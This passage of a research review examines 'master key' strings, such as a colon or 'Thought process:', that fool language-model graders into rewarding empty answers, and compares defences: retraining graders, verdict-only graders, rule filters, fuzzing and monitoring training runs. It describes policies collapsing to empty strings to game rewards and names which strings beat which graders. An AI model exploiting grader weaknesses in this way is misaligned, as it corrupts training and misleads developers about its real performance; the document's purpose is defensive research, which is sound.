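The method of reading the verdict can't explain every difference between the studies, however. Qwen2.5-7B answers in one word, yet the later study has higher rates for it. On AIME, the ten single-key rates from the 2025 experiment add up to 38.9%. The share of problems on which at least one of the ten keys works can't exceed that sum, and would come near it only if almost no two keys worked on the same problem. Li and colleagues report a share of 37.4%. Some other detail of the setup must have made the grader more lenient, and neither paper contains enough information to identify it.

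### How universal the triggers are

The data don't support calling these strings "universal" in the sense that one string fools nearly every grader. The curly bracket works on Qwen3.6-35B but fails completely on Qwen3.8-27B. On the same GSM8K questions, "Thought process:" fools one grader 90.9% of the time and another 0% of the time. The phrases from 2024 raised the scores given by one larger model and lowered those given by another.

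The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that most general-purpose graders accept some short, empty string on a large share of questions. This was true of all six open models, from three developers, that Li and colleagues searched, and ten strings chosen for other graders were enough to show it on GSM8K. Qwen3.8-27B is the clearest exception so far among general-purpose models. Which string works depends on the grader, the prompt and the kind of question.

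A developer who finds a master key for one grader therefore has good reason to try it on the next, but rejecting the known strings doesn't show that a grader is safe. General-Verifier accepted each string transferred from other models less than 4% of the time. Li and colleagues then tried ten strings that imitated parts of its own prompt, a different kind of trigger from an empty answer. At least one of the ten succeeded on 32% of 100 MATH problems, but on only 1% of GSM8K problems.

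## Training and designing graders that reject empty answers

A developer could filter out every known master key, but a policy can switch to a string the filter doesn't catch. Most work on defences therefore changes the grader, either by training it on responses that contain no answer or by giving it a narrower task.

### Solutions cut to one sentence

Zhao and colleagues trained the two Master-RMs on 180,000 examples. They took 160,000 of these from data published by the developers of Multi-sub RM. Each of these has a question, a reference answer, a response from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B. For the other 20,000, Zhao's team drew questions from the same data and had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO.

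In one question, a Mr. Wang insures property for 120,000 yuan at an annual premium of 5%. The shortened response stops after explaining that finding the premium begins with identifying the insured amount. That sentence is fluent, relevant and correct, but it doesn't contain the answer, 6,000 yuan.

Examples like this probably teach a grader more than the ten master keys would, because a grader trained on ten fixed strings could memorise them. The 20,000 sentences differ from each other and share words with their questions, so the best clue that the label should be NO is the missing answer. Each question also appears in the original data with a full response. Where that response was right, the grader gets the same question and reference answer twice, once with a solution and once with only its opening. The researchers kept all ten keys out of the training data, so the keys remained a fair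 test.

Qwen2.5-72B is an odd choice of teacher, since it accepts about two thirds of empty answers itself. This seems to have done little harm, presumably because it labelled only real attempts, which it judges well. It would have judged the shortened solutions poorly, but those were labelled NO automatically.

The training itself was ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It minimised

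−Σ log P(y | q, o, a\*),

where y is the correct label for response o, so each update made the right verdict more probable. One pass through the data in batches of 128 takes about 1,400 updates.

### What the extra examples achieved

A grader that outputs NO more often will accept fewer empty answers, but it may also reject correct ones. The table therefore shows the false positive rate for the ten keys next to three measures of ordinary grading: agreement with human judgments on 500 responses, and accuracy on VerifyBench and a harder version of it.

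| Grader | Average FPR | Agreement with people (kappa) | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | high | 0.88 | 93.25% | 81.30% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 0.87 | 95.15% | 86.80% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 | 94.15% | 84.30% |

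The Master-RMs gained their robustness with almost no loss in grading quality. Both are more accurate than the models they started from, and differences of 0.01 in kappa are too small to matter with 500 responses.

However, the shortened solutions account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM has the same starting model, prompt and 160,000 examples as Master-RM-7B but lacks the 20,000 shortened solutions, and its average error rate was already 1.1%. Adding the shortened solutions lowered that to 0.1%, mostly by reducing the rate on NaturalReasoning from 5.2% to 0.7%.

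The extra examples also helped much less against strings that other researchers found later. Li and colleagues tried several hundred strings from their automated search on both graders. The table shows how often at least one worked.

| Grader | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 2.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 2.3% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.3% |

These rates are low for so many strings, but Master-RM-7B does only slightly better than Multi-sub RM. One reason may be that the 20,000 shortened solutions differ in wording but are all the same kind of bad answer.

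### Variety matters more than number

Li and colleagues tested how variety affects Omni-Judge. They sorted the 265 strings found on Llama models into nine kinds by visible features. Some kinds are short fragments of ordinary text, others contain chat markers, and one imitates part of a grader's prompt. Two kinds made up 87% of the collection, and five had only two strings each.

Each version of the grader was trained on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, usually after a short lead-in such as "Therefore". The other half was split equally among strings on their own, strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. Only the choice of strings changed between versions. The researchers then tested each version with the 572 strings from other model families. At least one of these strings had fooled the original Omni-Judge on 30.4% of questions.

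| Strings used in training | Questions where at least one of 572 strings worked | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each of a different kind | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 3.99% | 100% |
| 20, spread over the kinds | 12.50% | 100% |
| 50, spread over the kinds | 99.92% | 100% |
| the 10 strongest | 98.17% | 100% |
| the ten master keys | 15.00% | 100% |
| all 265, each kind equally often | 10.00% | 100% |
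| all 265, drawn at random | 32.25% | 100% |

Training on ten varied strings protected the grader better than training on all 265. Training on the ten strongest strings, those that had worked on the most questions, left it far more vulnerable than no training at all. The version trained on five strings had the lowest rate of wrong acceptances, but it rejected 16.5% of correct answers, so it may have become too ready to output NO.

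A lack of variety in the training strings can make a grader worse. After training on the random draw, the grader failed 71.7% of the time on the Multi-subject questions, up from 34.0% before training. Nearly all of these failures came from strings that imitate part of the prompt, a kind that made up only two of the 265 training strings. Giving every kind of string equal weight lowered the failure rate to 17.0%.

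Li and colleagues explain the bad result for 50 strings similarly, noting that 41 of them came from just two kinds. That can't be the whole explanation, since the random draw was even more lopsided and did much better. Each row also comes from a single training run, and results that jump from 4% to almost 100% suggest that the training was unstable. Two automatic methods of sorting the same 265 strings, again with equal weight for each group, left rates of 96.75% and 99.58%. So variety helps only if the groups reflect how the strings work, which a developer may not know in advance.

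The effect also hasn't appeared on other graders. For Multi-sub RM, the rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% with 5, 10, 20 or 50 training strings, though it was only 1.5% to begin with. For Qwen3-30B, random and balanced selection both lowered the rate from 98.3% to about 0.5%.

The paper mistakenly calls the row with the ten master keys the Master-RM recipe. The Master-RMs were never trained on those keys, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about Zhao and colleagues' method.

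The most useful lesson may be that graders need to be tested on strings from outside their training collection. All eight versions in the table failed on at most 1.25% of questions with strings from the Llama collection they were trained on. A developer who tested only the Llama strings would have approved all eight, including the two that failed on almost every question with strings from elsewhere.

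### Does training only cover known strings?

Those two failures are the best evidence for the common objection that each fix works only on the strings it was built for, but there is also good evidence against it. The extra training data for the Master-RMs contained sentences and no bare symbols, yet on NaturalReasoning, Master-RM-7B accepted a blank space 0.1% of the time and a colon 2.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% and 11.0% for Multi-sub RM. The hardened Qwen3-30B also rejected nearly all empty responses during training, although it had never trained on one.

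Li and colleagues also repeated their search from a different random starting point, which produced 3,954 new strings. At least one of these fooled the balanced version of Omni-Judge on 12.3% of questions, close to the earlier 10.0%. For the hardened versions of Multi-sub RM and Qwen3-30B, the rates rose from about 0.5% to 8.8% and 10.3%. Some increase was to be expected, because there were at least seven times as many strings and only one had to work. But the new strings came from the same search method and two of the same models, so this was a fairly mild test of generalisation.

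The researchers also searched for strings using the hardened graders themselves. They found none that worked on Omni-Judge in 50 attempts or on Qwen3-30B in 807. On Multi-sub RM, 18 of 685 attempts succeeded. Fifteen of these imitated part of the prompt, and two succeeded because of ordinary grading mistakes, such as accepting a polynomial with a wrong coefficient.

I think the objection is too strong as a general claim but a fair warning about any single round of training. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that, for programs that check the work of AI agents, repeated rounds of search and repair stopped more attacks than a single repair, while most legitimate solutions still passed.

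A repair can't be judged only by how many errors it removes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared ways to repair the checkers used in reinforcement learning. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

### Small graders that give only a verdict

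The xVerify models resist empty answers well, although Chen, Yu and colleagues (*xVerify*, 2025) built them for a different purpose. The team wanted small graders that could find the final answer in a long, rambling solution and compare it with the reference. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 test sets and selected about 37,000 for training. GPT-4o labelled each of these twice, and people checked the difficult mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed.

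The developers then enlarged the training set to about 43,000 examples by rewriting mathematical expressions in equivalent ways, renumbering multiple-choice options and applying more than a thousand patterns to the sentence containing the final answer. Some patterns only add a colon or a space before the answer. Training on these may have taught the models that such symbols don't affect correctness, though nobody has tested this.

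Huang and colleagues compared these models with other trained graders on correct and incorrect answers that a rule-based program had rejected. The last column gives each grader's highest acceptance rate across six families of misleading answers, including symbols, gibberish and bare claims of correctness.

| Grader | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Highest rate for misleading answers |
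|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 79% | 62% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |

xVerify-3B misses more correct answers than General-Verifier does, but it is far harder to fool. No policy learned to exploit xVerify-0.5B in the training runs by Lyu and colleagues, despite the planted strings.

Huang and colleagues recommend graders of this type. The untrained LLaMA3 models showed that a direct verdict is not enough by itself. But the trained graders that go straight to a verdict (Multi-sub RM, the Master-RMs and xVerify) are fairly robust, while General-Verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier, which were trained to reason first, are not. Robustness may therefore depend on combining training with a direct verdict. The graders also differ in their training data, so a proper test would use the same examples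 to train one model both to give a direct verdict and to reason first.

### Rules before the grader

Rule-based programs are almost immune to empty answers, because a string such as a colon doesn't match a reference answer such as 72. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH problems in which a program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, while a grader accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. But programs can have bugs, and the same review mentions a program that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Programs also handle varied answers badly. On VerifyBench, the widely used program math-verify was right only 66.95% of the time.

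In Huang and colleagues' training runs, a grader checked only the answers that a program had rejected. Using an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter grader this way added 25.7% to the training time. In separate tests on fixed responses, the program and grader together accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the program alone, and over 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

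This arrangement is good for accuracy, but it doesn't block master keys. The program always rejects a colon and passes it to the grader, so the combined false positive rate for that string is the same as the grader's.

A rule works better if it can reject responses before they reach the grader. The simplest rule gives no reward to a blank response. In the runs by Li and colleagues with the ordinary Qwen3-30B, this would have removed 88% of the false positives. Even if a program extracts the final answer before grading, a response can still give a symbol instead of an answer. When the reference is a number, the program could also require at least one digit. That would reject all ten master keys, but it would also reject answers written out in words.

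Cleaning the input is less dependable. Li and colleagues removed special markers from the responses and standardised the spacing before Qwen3-30B graded them, and its failure rate went from 96% to 97%. Ordinary text could fool this grader, so cleaning had little to remove. Cleaning should help Omni-Judge more, since few strings fooled it after the researchers dropped those with chat markers and similar features from the test set. But they did not test Omni-Judge on cleaned responses, and their filter also dropped strings with everyday words such as "answer" and "yes", which a cleaning program would have to leave in.

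Changing the grader's prompt is no more reliable. Leaving out the question helps some graders but not others, and asking for step-by-step grading can make the problem worse.

### Testing before training

Software developers often test a program by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs, a method called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to the rule-based checkers used in reinforcement learning. Ray wrote some checkers with deliberate bugs and stricter versions without them, ran both on the same responses, and looked for responses that only the buggy version accepted.

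One buggy mathematics checker took the first number in a response as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and also tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. Such bugs are easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed set of responses found one that exploited the checker within two attempts.

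Ray also tested math-verify on 100 responses. It accepted all 40 correct ones and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those 10 contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted the same 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones. It rejected only wrong answers that math-verify had accepted, so the drop in acceptances from 50 to 40 doesn't show a drawback of strictness, as Ray suggests. There is better evidence of a drawback in the number of responses each checker could read, which was 76 for the stricter one and 90 for math-verify. On more varied answers, the stricter checker might well reject correct ones.

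The study covers only programs and trains no language models, but its method of comparison would also work for graders. The strict version could be a simple rule that rejects any response without an answer, and each disagreement between the rule and the grader would point to a possible master key. The audit by Lyu and colleagues adds the policy's own habits to such a test. It needs about 6,600 verdicts per grader for 14 strings, plus 4,000 responses from the policy. Those responses are about 5% of what the policy writes in one of their training runs.

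### Monitoring during training

Developers can't test a grader against every string before training, so they also need to monitor the training run. A sudden drop in response length is the most obvious warning sign, but it can appear late. In one run by Li and colleagues, the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149 and only empty strings from about step 170. At 16 responses per step, developers would have had only about 300 responses in which to notice the change.

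Monitoring length alone also misses many cases. The three GSM8K runs by Li and colleagues that collapsed ended with average responses of 0, 34 and 40 words, so an alarm set at 30 words would have caught only the first. Long gibberish wouldn't trigger it either. The KL divergence from the starting model, which surged in the original collapsed run, should rise with both gibberish and empty answers. But it also rises when a policy learns something useful, so a sudden jump is more informative than a high value.

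A second grader not used for the reward can show when the training grader's score no longer reflects the quality of the responses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as the training grader for medical questions and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade a separate set of test responses every 20 steps. The stronger model cost about 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training response. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same responses kept rising to 72%.

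The second grader doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work. If it were always too strict by the same amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't fall while the other curve rose. The method can fail if the second grader's errors change as the policy changes, for example because both graders accept the same master key.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the reward harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each step. On science questions, this raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, although the score still fell well below its peak. Ignoring some criteria probably wouldn't help against a colon that the grader accepts under every criterion.

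Adding graders may not give much independent protection. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading graders overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. For empty answers, counting identical responses to different questions may be more useful than adding another grader. This check would have exposed the original collapsed run, in which almost every response ended up as the same two words.
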